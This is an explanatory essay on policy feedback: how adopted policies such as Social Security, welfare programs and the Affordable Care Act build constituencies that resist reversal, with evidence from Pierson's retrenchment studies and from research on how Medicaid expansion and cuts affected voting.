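# Policy feedback: how adopted policies create defenders, and whether provisional adoption stays reversible

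## What policy feedback is, and what it means to reverse a policy

Policy feedback is the effect that an existing policy has on later politics, including on the policy's own survival. Political scientists use the term mostly for public programs such as pensions, health insurance, farm supports and taxes. Research on policy feedback studies how laws affect politics, while the usual account of policymaking explains how demands from voters, parties and interest groups lead to laws. Once a law provides benefits or contracts, the people and organisations that gain from it become its constituency and may act to keep it.

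Social Security, the US federal program that pays pensions to retired workers and benefits to disabled people and surviving relatives, shows how far law and practice can differ. Congress could legally end the program this year. The U.S. Code still includes the 1935 clause reserving Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the Social Security Act. The U.S. Supreme Court cited that clause in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), a case about a deported man whose pension the government had stopped. The Court held that workers who have paid in do not own their future benefits in the way that the buyer of a private annuity does.

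No major party's agenda includes repealing Social Security outright. In February 2026 the program paid 70.8 million people an average of $1,928 a month, according to the Social Security Administration. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, reports that 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats oppose benefit cuts.

President Franklin Roosevelt seems to have planned for this. In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration then working at the Treasury, suggested to him that the payroll taxes behind Social Security had been a mistake. According to Gulick's note of the conversation, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum*, Roosevelt conceded the economic point but said the taxes were there to give contributors a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever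 scrap my social security program." The Supreme Court later rejected most of the legal right, but the political right has held for more than eighty years.

### Where the idea came from

In a 1935 book on the US tariff of 1930, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics." For example, manufacturers that had grown under the protection of the Civil War's high import duties feared foreign competition, so they fought to keep the duties after the war. Schattschneider judged the tariff "politically invincible," but Congress had already authorised the president in 1934 to negotiate lower duties with other countries. US tariffs then fell for decades, so the founding example of policy feedback is also a case of lawmakers undoing a well-defended policy.

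Political scientists were slow to follow up the remark, as Pierson (1993) complained in *When Effect Becomes Cause*. Two of the books Pierson drew on did most to change this. In his 1974 study of British and Swedish social policy, Hugh Heclo argued that governments "puzzle" as well as "power". By puzzling he meant that officials have to work out what to do, and they mostly start from the policies they already have. Once a country had insured its workers against one risk, civil servants tended to treat social insurance as the natural answer to the next. A disliked policy could also shape its successors. Reformers in both countries started out wanting to replace the poor law, the old and humiliating system of relief for the destitute.

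Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) examines the pensions that the United States paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. After Congress first loosened the rules, veterans organised and demanded more. In Skocpol's account, a policy alters later politics by changing the goals and strength of social groups and by changing what the state can administer. But middle-class reformers saw the pensions as a scandal of party patronage, and their distaste helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s. Scholars now call it self-undermining feedback when a policy's costs or failures build support for changing or ending it.

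### Pierson's grid

Pierson's contribution was to sort these scattered arguments into two mechanisms. Resource effects are changes that a policy makes to the money, organisation, access or incentives of political actors. Interpretive effects are changes to what people know, expect or think they are owed. Each mechanism can act on government elites, social groups (chiefly organised interests) or the mass public, which gives six combinations. The examples below all come from Pierson's article.

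| | Government elites | Social groups | Mass public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resource effects** | Administrative capacity: Sweden's existing public works programs helped it to adopt large-scale job creation in the 1930s | Spoils, openings for organisers, funding and access: AARP, the lobby for older Americans, grew by selling health insurance | Lock-in: postwar US housing and transport policy drew families and firms into the suburbs |
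| **Interpretive effects** | Policy learning: officials reused social insurance for new risks | Policy learning, and the visibility and traceability of effects: reform groups took Civil War pensions as a warning | Visibility and traceability: voters resent indirect taxes less because they notice them less |

Every older American gains from a strong lobby for the old, whether or not they pay its dues, so each has a reason to let others pay. AARP got around this problem by selling members something they wanted for themselves. Before 1965, many older people had poor health coverage, and AARP sold them insurance. After Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65, AARP sold policies that covered gaps in Medicare. People joined for the insurance, and this made the lobby larger. Swedish unions grew in a similar way where the state let them run the unemployment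 funds.

Sweden and Britain in the Depression illustrate how existing policies affect what governments do next. Sweden had little unemployment insurance but an established system of public works, which officials could build on when they wanted to increase spending to end the slump. British officials had inherited offices built to pay unemployment benefit, which made it easier to expand benefits than to create jobs.

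Lock-in occurs when commitments made under a policy make abandoning it much harder than never adopting it would have been. Pierson took the idea from economic history, where Brian Arthur had listed the conditions under which an inferior technology can remain dominant. For example, once people had bought houses in American suburbs and employers had moved there, later governments had fewer options on energy use or school desegregation, even without any lobbying. There is often no conflict over a locked-in policy, because people no longer seriously discuss the alternatives.

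The last cell depends on two tests that Pierson borrowed from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Voters react to a policy only if they notice a result (visibility) and can connect it to a government decision and to someone they can credit or blame (traceability). A manufacturer sees at once what a tariff does for its profits, but a shopper who pays a little more for shoes is unlikely to think of trade policy. Politicians can exploit this difference by designing laws whose benefits are early and obvious and whose costs come late, through a long chain of causes. Roosevelt's payroll tax applied the same insight in an unusual way, by making a cost visible so that people would feel they had earned the benefit.

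Scholars now study the mass public column as mass feedback, which works through the opinions and votes of ordinary citizens. The other two columns make up elite feedback, which works through organised interests, officials and governments. The distinction matters for reversal because a program with weak support among voters can still have the backing of hospitals or state governors.

Pierson acknowledged that these effects are not a law of politics. The article's cases are illustrations, mostly chosen because feedback was easy to see in them, and Pierson wrote that "we do not know" how common such effects are. Pierson thought the evidence was thinnest for resource effects on government elites, and suspected that effects on the mass public would prove the most important, although few had studied them. New policies can also mobilize opponents. When Congress passed regulations in the early 1970s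 that affected many industries, business executives discovered common interests and built or revived lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a more recent study of public opinion on the 2010 US health law, Jacobs and Mettler likewise note that feedback does not always occur and that its form varies considerably when it does.

### Four ways to lose a policy

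Reversing an adopted policy means ending or substantially undoing it, whether by repeal, deep cuts or expiry. These routes differ mainly in who has to act.

In a repeal, lawmakers pass a new law that cancels the old one. The British Parliament repealed the income tax in 1816 to "a thundering peal of applause," according to Tax Journal's *A brief history of budgets*. A cutback leaves the policy in force but pays less, or pays fewer people. Cutbacks to social programs are usually called retrenchment, and Pierson later argued that the politics of retrenchment are very different from those of expansion. Both repeals and cutbacks require a policy's opponents to assemble a majority, in public, for taking something away.

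A sunset clause shifts that burden to a law's defenders. It ends the law, or part of it, on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so the defenders now need the majority. The default outcome, meaning what happens if lawmakers do nothing, is then expiry, whereas most laws continue by default.

A policy can also erode through inaction, without a vote or a specific date on which it changes. Congress last raised the US federal minimum wage in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and then left it there for more than fifteen years while prices rose, so it was worth less every year. This is not reversal as defined above, because lawmakers didn't undo anything, but it can weaken a policy just as much. Social Security benefits are protected from this kind of erosion because they rise automatically with inflation.

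An expiry date does not guarantee that a policy will end. The British government reintroduced the income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and in law it is still temporary. It lapses every 5 April, and Parliament reimposes it each year in a Finance Bill. Like Social Security, which has no expiry date, the tax is still in force.

Provisional adoption means putting a policy into force on the stated condition that lawmakers will review it and may end it. AI-designed policy here means public policy whose rules or settings an AI system mainly chose, whoever enacts and runs it. Provisional adoption is appealing for such policy because a public that cannot judge the design in advance could try it, then keep or drop it based on the results. But policy feedback may affect whether the public can still drop it by then.

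### The Affordable Care Act and the rules of Congress

Much of the best recent evidence on reversal comes from the Affordable Care Act, the American law that President Barack Obama signed in 2010. It survived a repeal attempt in 2017, but then cuts in 2025 reduced its funding and one of its subsidies expired. Three parts of the law matter most here.

The first is the expansion of Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states jointly fund. The act opened it to adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level. In 2012 the Supreme Court made the expansion optional for each state. The federal government covers 90 percent of the cost of the newly eligible group, according to PolicyRisk's summary of current law. By May 2026, 41 states (counting the District of Columbia) had adopted the expansion and ten had not, according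 to *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026), a tracker from the health policy research group KFF. In seven of the 41, voters forced the decision by ballot initiative. Thirteen have trigger laws, which end the expansion or reopen the question if the federal share falls.

The act also set up insurance marketplaces, called exchanges, where people without cover from an employer or a public program can buy a private plan. To make those plans affordable, it created the premium tax credit. In 2026, the credit is available to households with incomes between 100 and 400 percent of the poverty level (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A household is expected to pay a set percentage of its income, and the credit covers the rest of the price of a benchmark plan. For example, if a family earns $50,000 a year, the percentage is 8 and the benchmark plan costs $9,000 a year,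 the family's share is $4,000 and the credit is worth $5,000. If the percentage goes up, the family pays more even if the insurer's price stays the same.

Congress made the credit larger and opened it to more people for the tax years 2021 through 2025, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Premium Tax Credit and 2026 Exchange Premiums* describes as temporary. The enhancement then lapsed and the original credit remained. Because the credit requires a minimum income, many adults below the poverty level in states that refused the Medicaid expansion earn too much for Medicaid and too little for the credit. A KFF analysis of July 2026 put their number at 1.2 million, according to Becker's *1.2 million adults in states without expanded Medicaid fall into coverage gap*. The Becker's article added that the 2025 budget law, HR 1, cut the financial incentive for the remaining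 states to expand Medicaid and introduced work requirements.

How hard a policy is to reverse depends on procedure. A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, opponents of most bills can also prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. A party with a bare majority therefore cannot repeal an ordinary law on its own.

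Budget reconciliation, a procedure dating from 1974, is the main way around the Senate's usual 60-vote hurdle. It limits debate on certain budget bills, so a simple majority is enough to pass them, with the vice president breaking a tie. The bill has to stick to spending, taxes and debt. Any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose, and it takes 60 votes to keep such a provision in. In the case of the Affordable Care Act, fifty senators and the vice president can cut Medicaid money or abolish the tax credit, but they would struggle to remove the rule that insurers must accept people who are already ill.

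Repeal through reconciliation still requires the House, half the Senate and the president to agree at the same time. Republicans passed a reconciliation bill repealing much of the act in the winter of 2015–16, but Obama vetoed it and the House fell short of the two thirds it needed to override him. Letting a law expire takes much less, because outside reconciliation 41 senators can block the renewal of a law that is about to lapse, just as they can block the repeal of a permanent one.

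## Why taking benefits away is harder than granting them

Congress's rules make American laws hard to undo, but a British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons faces few such obstacles. Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister from 1979 to 1990, had comfortable majorities and wanted a smaller welfare state. Ronald Reagan, US president from 1981 to 1989, had similar aims, but Republicans never controlled both houses of Congress during his presidency. Paul Pierson compared the two governments in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) and concluded that both had achieved far less than they wanted. He extended the comparison to Germany and Sweden in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996).

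Pierson argued that cutting welfare programs differs from expanding them because politicians face a different task and existing programs have acquired defenders. Many scholars at the time explained the growth of welfare states by the strength of unions and left-wing parties. If that explanation also worked in reverse, Britain should have seen deep cuts, since the share of its workers in unions fell from over 55 percent in 1979 to 35 percent in 1993 and the Conservatives won four elections in a row. Yet spending on education, health, housing and cash benefits fell only from 26.1 percent of trend GDP (national income with the business cycle smoothed out) in 1979 to 25.6 percent in 1990.

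### Concentrated losses and scattered gains

Cutting a benefit takes something tangible from people who know they had it, while the gain goes to taxpayers in general, in amounts too small to notice, or to the economy at some later date. Suppose a program pays $1,000 a year to each of one million people, and 50 million taxpayers cover the cost at $20 each. Abolishing it would take $1 billion a year from recipients and save taxpayers the same amount. Suppose also that most people would follow the issue and act on it, such as by writing to a representative or switching parties, only if they had at least $50 at stake. Most taxpayers would then do nothing to save $20, but a recipient might act to keep $1,000.

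Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy a gain of the same size, makes the imbalance worse. Pierson took the idea from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Suppose losses count double. When an earlier government created the program, it got credit for the $1 billion that recipients gained. Taxpayers didn't object, because each lost only $20, which even counted double was below the $50 at which anyone would act. A government that abolishes the program takes the $1 billion away from recipients and gets twice as much blame as the earlier government got credit.

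Taxes are losses too, so loss aversion alone would not protect a program. If taxpayers felt the tax for each new program as keenly as recipients feel a cut, governments would have struggled to build welfare states. Pierson noted that governments often avoided this problem by calling the tax a "contribution" to social insurance.

The example ignores the possibility that recipients will leave the protest to others, just as older Americans could leave it to others to pay for a lobby. Existing organisations help with this problem. By the late 1980s AARP had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, of whom more than 100 worked on legislation. Even recipients with no organisation can worry a politician, because a rival party can tell them at the next election who cut their benefits. There are also many of them. Pierson cites an estimate by the sociologist Peter Flora that in many countries almost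 half the electorate received either a benefit or a wage from the welfare state, counting people who worked in schools, hospitals and social services.

Politicians who expand programs therefore seek credit, while those who cut them mostly practise blame avoidance, a term Pierson borrowed from the political scientist Kent Weaver. They hide the cut, spread the responsibility for it or drop the idea. Thatcher's strong government could pass almost anything, but voters knew exactly whom to hold responsible. Reagan needed many more people to agree, and could share the blame with them. Pierson saw no theoretical reason to expect a strong government's greater power to pass cuts to outweigh its greater exposure to blame, or the reverse.

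### Four welfare states under pressure

Pierson chose countries where radical cuts seemed likely. Britain and the United States had elected conservatives who were openly hostile to much of social policy, and Germany and Sweden had suffered severe budget shocks. The table gives social security transfers, meaning cash benefits such as pensions and unemployment pay, as a percentage of GDP. Pierson's article took the figures from the OECD, an organization of rich democracies.

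| | 1974 | 1982 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9.8 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Germany | 14.6 | 17.7 | 15.3 |
| Sweden | 14.3 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| United States | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.8 (1989) |

All four countries spent a larger share of national income on transfers at the end of the period than at the beginning. The peak in the early 1980s was partly due to the recession of those years, which raised unemployment. A few programs still shrank considerably. British spending on housing and similar services fell from 3.4 to 2.1 percent of trend GDP between 1979 and 1990, and German spending on pensions fell from 12.7 to 11.2 percent.

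Germany's 1989 pension reform saved money with the support of every party except the Greens. It lowered benefits slightly, raised the retirement age and increased contributions, but kept the system's basic design. A few years later, as the costs of reunification mounted, Germany added a new insurance program for long-term care, even though the head of the main industry association had called the original proposal a declaration of war on German industry.

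Sweden had the worst crisis of the four. Unemployment, including people on government work schemes, rose from 3 percent in 1989 to over 12 percent in 1993, and public spending reached 73 percent of GDP. The centre-right coalition that governed from 1991 to 1994 was somewhat willing to make cuts. It lowered unemployment benefit from 90 to 80 percent of previous earnings, made people wait longer before they could claim it, and raised the retirement age from 65 to 66. The coalition negotiated its main crisis packages with the opposition Social Democrats, who then won the 1994 election on a promise to close the deficit mainly through taxes.

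In polls in several of these countries, support for social spending dipped when the economy did badly and recovered as soon as serious cuts looked likely. In the United States the recovery began in 1982, right after Reagan's first round of cuts. Pierson found no sign anywhere that cuts made further cuts easier. Some people at the time had feared, and others had hoped, that middle-class people would leave shrinking public programs and stop voting for them.

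### What Reagan and Thatcher did cut

Thatcher's most successful cutback was in council housing, the homes that local authorities rented out. Her government sold about 1.5 million of them to their tenants and cut subsidies for those who went on renting. Unlike most cutbacks, this one gave people something valuable, and the government could claim credit for it. The sales also split tenants who might have fought the subsidy cuts together into owners and renters.

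Pensions came second. The government changed the formula for raising the basic state pension each year, which saved little at first but a great deal over time. It also tried to abolish SERPS, a supplementary pension tied to earnings, but strong opposition, even from the employers' federation, made it settle for gradual reductions and tax incentives for private pensions. SERPS was vulnerable because Parliament had created it only in 1975. Older pension systems are much harder to replace, since workers would have to pay for their parents' pensions while saving for their own.

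Other British programs held up better. Early talk of privatising parts of the National Health Service caused such an outcry that by the end of the decade ministers were promising it was "safe with us". The poll tax was a flat charge on each adult, which Pierson describes as a way to squeeze local social spending. It was so unpopular that it helped end Thatcher's career.

Reagan's cuts came almost entirely in 1981, when Republicans and southern Democrats in Congress formed a loose coalition. They reversed a decade of growth in housing programs for the poor, and cut unemployment insurance and Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash benefit for poor families. The states shared responsibility for the last two with the federal government, and many were short of money, so much of the cutting took place at state level. AFDC was also vulnerable because states did not have to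 raise benefits with inflation. In 1982 Congress rejected further budget cuts by a wide margin. That year Reagan also proposed handing AFDC and food stamps to the states in return for Washington taking on all of Medicaid, but the plan found no sponsor in Congress. Social Security had a funding problem, and in 1983 both parties relied on a bipartisan commission for political cover in dealing with it.

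Pierson's 1994 book grouped the methods that worked into obfuscation, division and compensation. Obfuscation means making a cut hard to see or to trace to anyone, as with the British pension formula. A government can also delay the effect for years or pass the decision to another level of government. Division means cutting some recipients' benefits and sparing others' so that they don't unite. Compensation means giving something to the people who could do the government the most harm, such as the tax breaks for private pensions, which used up part of the savings. The methods overlap, and the sale of council houses was both division and compensation.

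Some measures that took no money from any recipient may have mattered more in the long run than direct cuts. Pierson called direct cuts programmatic retrenchment, and used the term systemic retrenchment for changes that make future cuts easier. *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years* (Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer, 2019) lists four kinds of systemic retrenchment from Pierson's book: starving the government of revenue, turning public opinion against social spending, changing the rules by which governments decide on it, and weakening the groups that defend it. Thatcher's laws against the unions belong to the last kind. The political scientist Peter Starke objected that the concept depends on guessing what later governments will cut.

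A budget crisis can also help a government cut benefits by letting it present the cuts as a rescue. But the government usually needs the opposition to confirm that there is a crisis, and the opposition will do so only if the cuts are moderate. Left-wing parties can also present cuts as a rescue. *How Do Social Democrats Legitimize Cutbacks* (2025), a study of the Swedish Social Democrats since the 1990s, finds that the party has portrayed welfare cuts as a way to safeguard the welfare state.

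### Whether voters really punish cuts

The argument assumes that voters punish politicians who cut benefits. By 2019, researchers had compared election results with earlier cuts in many countries. Jensen and colleagues report that several of these studies found no systematic punishment of the parties responsible, although at least one later study suggested otherwise. Voters also care about other things, such as the economy and the candidates, and many will accept some cuts to keep public finances stable.

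Pierson's reply is that governments go through only with cuts they think they can survive, usually after hiding or softening them, so the lack of punishment may only mean that blame avoidance works. Jensen and colleagues note that the election studies could not control for such efforts. They also point to evidence that policymakers mostly behave as if cuts could badly hurt them at the next election, and they think this evidence is enough to sustain the main argument.

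This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever voters don't punish a cut, one can say the government disguised it well. A fair test would compare visible and hidden cuts of similar size and see whether governments lose votes only for the visible ones. Until someone settles that, it is safer to claim only that politicians have repeatedly backed away from open attacks on popular programs.

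### How to measure a cut

A more damaging criticism was that Pierson had missed many of the cuts. Total spending is a poor measure of what a program offers each person. If the number of unemployed people doubles while the government lowers each person's benefit by 30 percent, total spending rises by 40 percent. Pierson warned of this in his 1996 article and also examined the reforms closely, but critics thought his argument still relied too heavily on the spending tables.

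In *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, Korpi and Palme (2003) instead measured legal entitlements, or what social insurance promised to people, in 18 countries between 1975 and 1995. On this measure, the long growth of social rights had turned into a decline, with significant retrenchment in several countries. They also found that which parties governed still mattered after accounting for economic conditions and the number of institutions able to block a law, whereas Pierson had suggested that the strength of unions and the left counted for much less than it once had.

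Allan and Scruggs (2004), in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies*, built a yearly record of replacement rates, the share of a worker's normal take-home pay that a benefit replaces. In Britain, unemployment benefit replaced 62.5 percent of an average worker's pay in 1975, 48 percent in 1980 and 30 percent in 1989. The average for all 18 countries rose by about one percentage point during the 1980s. Over roughly the years in which the British rate halved, transfers rose as a share of British GDP because so many more people were claiming. In the United States, the rate fell from 65 to 59 percent during the 1980s after unemployment benefit became taxable. Tables of benefit levels or gross spending would not show that cut.

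Allan and Scruggs found that unemployment benefits had dropped at least five points below their peak in 11 of the 18 countries. Sick pay had dropped that far in 11 of the 17 countries with a national scheme.

Pierson (2011), in *The Welfare State Over the Very Long Run*, answered the critics with Scruggs's own data, extended to 2002 and with pensions added. The data covered three programs in each of 18 countries, or 54 cases. Pierson classed a fall of ten percentage points or more as large and counted the large falls twice, from different starting points.

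| Large falls in replacement rates by 2002 | Pensions | Sick pay | Unemployment | Total of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the program's peak | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Compared with the early 1970s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Whether a benefit appears to have been cut can depend on the starting year. Irish pensions replaced 40 percent of a couple's earnings in 1971, 58 percent in 1990 and 53 percent in 2002, so they fell five points from their 1990 peak but were still 13 points higher than in 1971. Pierson preferred the earlier starting point, and argued that most large programs were more generous in 2002 than at the end of the post-war boom, despite ageing populations, slow growth and the decline of the unions.

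The early 1970s are a sensible baseline for judging whether rich countries have dismantled their welfare states, which they mostly have not done. But the peak is more relevant to whether a government can take back a benefit that people now receive. Measured from the peak, about a quarter of the programs suffered a large cut at some point in three decades, so such cuts were uncommon but possible. The true figure is probably higher because, as Pierson conceded, the data leave out cuts that governments had passed but scheduled for later, which are especially common in pensions. The data also miss programs that stay the same on paper while the need for them grows.

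Replacement rates also don't measure changes in the conditions attached to a benefit. In an article published in January 1996, Pierson doubted that the public would tolerate the large cuts that a new Republican majority in Congress was preparing. That August, Congress and President Bill Clinton replaced AFDC with time-limited aid tied to work. Hall (2015), in *Social Policy-Making for the Long Term*, part of a symposium on Pierson's book in the journal *PS*, sees this as one case of a wider shift. Hall agrees that the British and American welfare states remain very large, for the reasons Pierson gave. But both countries, and many others in Europe, came to require work or training in return for aid, which changed recipients' lives without necessarily saving money. Hall adds that public support for helping the poor had declined in Britain and the United States over thirty years, and thinks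 Pierson paid too little attention to such changes in attitude. Pierson (2015), in *Reflections on the Evolution of a Research Program*, took the symposium as broad agreement that the book's empirical claims had held up well, "with important exceptions".

Evidence since 1996 suggests that how easily a program can be cut depends more on whether its recipients can defend themselves than on whether it serves only the poor. The end of AFDC bears on the common belief that programs for the poor are easier to cut than programs for everyone, which Pierson rejected in 1996, partly because cutting aid to the poor saves so little money. Pensions and health care make up roughly 80 percent of welfare spending, and both have held up better than unemployment and sickness benefits. Almost everyone expects to grow old, and pensioners stay pensioners for decades. Few people expect to lose their jobs, and Pierson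 observes that those who do can seldom organise by the time the benefit arrives. They depend on unions to speak for them, so their benefits are at risk when unions weaken. Korpi and Palme's theory predicts the same pattern, so it is hard to choose between the two explanations on this evidence. Neither fully explains why Denmark and Sweden trimmed very generous benefits even though their unions stayed strong. Pierson attributes those cuts to fairly wide agreement that the old rates discouraged work.

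## How recipients become voters who defend a program

Some recipients defend their benefits much better than others. American pensioners have fought off cuts to Social Security for decades. Recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) also had income to lose, but the politicians who ended that program in 1996 seem to have suffered little at the polls. Scholars of mass feedback try to explain why a benefit turns some recipients into voters who protect it and leaves others as inactive as before.

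The usual explanation has four steps. First, a benefit gives people money, free time or security, which helps them take part in politics. Second, it makes their well-being depend on government, so they have a reason to follow what government does. Third, it gives them something in common, and they may start to see themselves as a group. Fourth, parties and lobbies can then find them and ask for their votes, letters and dues.

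### Pensioners and veterans

The political scientist Andrea Campbell traced these steps for Social Security in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and are now the most active. Campbell's *Policy Feedbacks and Medicaid on Its 60th Anniversary* (2025) summarises the reasons. Pensions lifted nearly all older people out of poverty and gave them time by letting them retire. A monthly government payment also gave them an obvious interest in politics and defined them as a group that politicians and lobbies such as AARP could address. The 2003 book also found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to take political action over Social Security because they depended on it more, whereas in most of American politics the rich are more active.

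This history fits the explanation, but it cannot show how much of the change was due to pensions. Older people also became healthier and better educated over the same decades, and there is no group of older Americans without Social Security to compare them with.

Suzanne Mettler had a better comparison in *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005), a study of the GI Bill. This 1944 law paid for veterans of the Second World War to go to college or train for a trade. Mettler surveyed veterans and found that those who had used the education benefits later joined more civic groups and did more in politics than similar veterans who had not. She thought this was partly because the government had treated them well and they felt they owed something in return. But veterans chose whether to study, so the ones who did may have been more public-spirited to begin with. They also became more active in general, which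 is different from organising to defend the GI Bill.

### Where the chain breaks

A benefit can discourage people from taking part in politics if they are treated badly when they seek it. A 1999 study by Joe Soss, based largely on interviews, compared people on AFDC with people on Social Security's disability insurance. AFDC recipients answered to caseworkers who had great power over them, and many concluded that speaking up was useless or risky. They tended to assume that the rest of government worked the same way. Disability recipients had more predictable dealings with officials and were more confident that the government would listen to them.

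How officials run a program seems to affect recipients' political participation more than whether the program is restricted to people on low incomes. Scholars once thought all programs with that restriction discouraged participation. Campbell cites Carolyn Barnes's research on a nutrition program for mothers and young children, in which recipients describe supportive meetings with staff. Jamila Michener found that Medicaid mobilises voters only where it is effective and officials run it well, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Medicaid and Obamacare Drive Voting* (2019). Turnout in recent national elections was about 1.1 percentage points lower in counties with the most burdensome Medicaid procedures than in those with the least burdensome, whether or not the state had expanded the program.

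People may also not notice that they are receiving a benefit. In *The Submerged State* (2011), Mettler examined benefits that the US government delivers through tax breaks, subsidised loans and private companies. About 60 percent of people who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social program. So did 44 percent of Social Security recipients, which suggests that some people do not think of a benefit they have paid for as a social program.

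Obama's 2009 stimulus law had the same problem. It cut taxes for 95 percent of workers, helped states avoid layoffs and, in its first year, paid for improvements to 22,000 miles of road but only 230 miles of new road. A year after it passed, almost two thirds of Americans in a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, cite it as spending that may have been good policy but gave voters little to notice.

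Voters who do notice a result may credit or blame the wrong people. Some residents of states that refused the Medicaid expansion turned against the Affordable Care Act, and Galvin and Thurston suggest that these residents blamed the law for their own state government's decision. In states that accepted the expansion, voters may fail to give the law credit. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, the expansion raised the law's popularity less in states with Republican governors, who may have played down its connection to the law.

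Even voters who value a program and know where it came from may not reward the party that passed it. In a 2010 poll, 95 percent of AARP members said it was important for a candidate to pledge to protect Social Security, but older people of both parties hold this view. Republicans who gained insurance through the Affordable Care Act became more likely to support the law, but not necessarily the Democrats. Galvin and Thurston see this as a problem for parties that hope to build a majority by passing popular laws. It may still help protect the program, since politicians in both parties could lose support by cutting it. Galvin and Thurston add that a program closely associated with one party is more vulnerable to cuts.

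### What happened when people gained insurance

People who sign up for a benefit differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the benefit's effect. Oregon created a much better comparison in 2008, when it drew names at random from a waiting list of about 90,000 people to fill 10,000 places in a Medicaid program for poor adults. Baicker and Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, matched the people on the list to Oregon's voting records.

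Winning the lottery only gave people the right to apply for Medicaid. Many winners did not complete an application or turned out not to qualify, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only about 25 percentage points. In the November 2008 presidential election, turnout was 34 percent among losers and roughly 0.6 points higher among winners. If coverage caused the whole difference, and only a quarter of winners had coverage because they won, then Medicaid raised turnout among that quarter by about four times as much, or 2.5 points.

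An effect of 2.5 points means 25 extra voters for every 1,000 people who gained coverage. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to a little over five. The effect was larger among men (5.4 points) and in counties that had voted for Obama (3.6 points).

Something other than insurance may have produced some of the extra votes. People might feel better about government after winning a prize from it. Under a 1993 federal law, public assistance offices are also supposed to offer their clients a voter registration form, and applicants would get one even if the state then turned them down. Baicker and Finkelstein found some signs that the extra votes came from newly registered voters.

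They found no increase in turnout at any later election up to November 2010, when the experiment ended because the lottery's losers had been able to enter a new one. Over the first two years, Medicaid almost eliminated the risk of catastrophic medical bills and reduced depression. Both effects should make it easier to vote, yet the extra turnout disappeared after one election.

The Affordable Care Act allowed a test on a much larger scale, because only some states expanded Medicaid. A poor adult in Kentucky could enrol in 2014, while a similar person across the border in Tennessee could not. Clinton and Sances (2018), in *The Politics of Policy*, compared changes in registration and turnout between similar counties on either side of such borders. They also asked whether feedback would occur for a law passed without any Republican votes, since earlier research had mostly covered programs with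 bipartisan support.

In counties where many people qualified, the expansion reduced the share of residents without insurance by about ten percentage points. Voter registration there was three to four points higher in both 2014 and 2016. Turnout was up to three points higher in 2014, but the difference had disappeared by 2016. Clinton and Sances think the registration forms may explain why the increase in registration lasted longer than the increase in turnout. They detected no effect on registration in counties where few people qualified.

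The turnout figure for 2014 is surprisingly large compared with Oregon's. If the newly insured made up about a tenth of a county and accounted for all three extra points, their turnout must have risen by around 30 points. Unless the estimate is too high, some of the extra votes probably came from other people. Campbell describes a study by Jake Haselswerdt in which turnout in House elections held up better in the expansion states among both Republicans and Democrats, so the expansion may have brought out its opponents too.

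### What happened when people lost it

Large, visible cuts are rare, so it is hard to test whether voters punish them. In 2005, two states each removed about a tenth of the people on their Medicaid programs. *The Politics of Welfare Retrenchment* (Kogan 2022) studies the elections that followed.

| | Tennessee | Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who lost coverage | About 170,000 | About 100,000 |
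| Who made the cut | Democratic governor, Phil Bredesen, by executive order | Republican governor, Matt Blunt, with the legislature |
| Income limit before the cut | 200 percent of the poverty level, and none for people whom insurers considered too ill to insure | About 75 percent of the poverty level |
| Next election for governor | 2006 | 2008 |
| Did the governor run again? | Yes | No |
| Effect on that election | Bredesen lost 1.1 to 1.8 points of the vote for each point of the population that lost coverage | None found |

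Kogan compared counties within each state, before and after the cuts. In some counties nearly one resident in ten lost coverage, and in others hardly anyone did. If voters punish cuts, the governor's party should have lost more support in counties where a larger share of residents lost coverage, and in Tennessee it did. About 3 percent of Tennesseans lost coverage, according to Tradeoffs (2023), so the estimate implies that in a county with average losses, Bredesen's vote share was three to five points lower than it would have been without the cuts. The method cannot detect anger that was equally strong across the state.

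Bredesen still won by the largest margin in nearly 25 years. The penalty was far too small to change that result, though it could have decided a close election. Kogan found no lasting effect in later elections for governor.

It is also unclear who punished him. Haselswerdt and Michener (2019), in *Disenrolled*, found that turnout in the same election did worse in the counties with the largest coverage losses. They concluded that losing coverage discouraged people from voting more than it angered them into it. Their results for the governor's share of the vote were weaker than those of Kogan, who included more elections. Kogan thinks people who voted anyway changed sides. Some of them may never have been on Medicaid, since the cuts also affected hospitals in the worst-hit counties, which had to treat more patients who could not pay.

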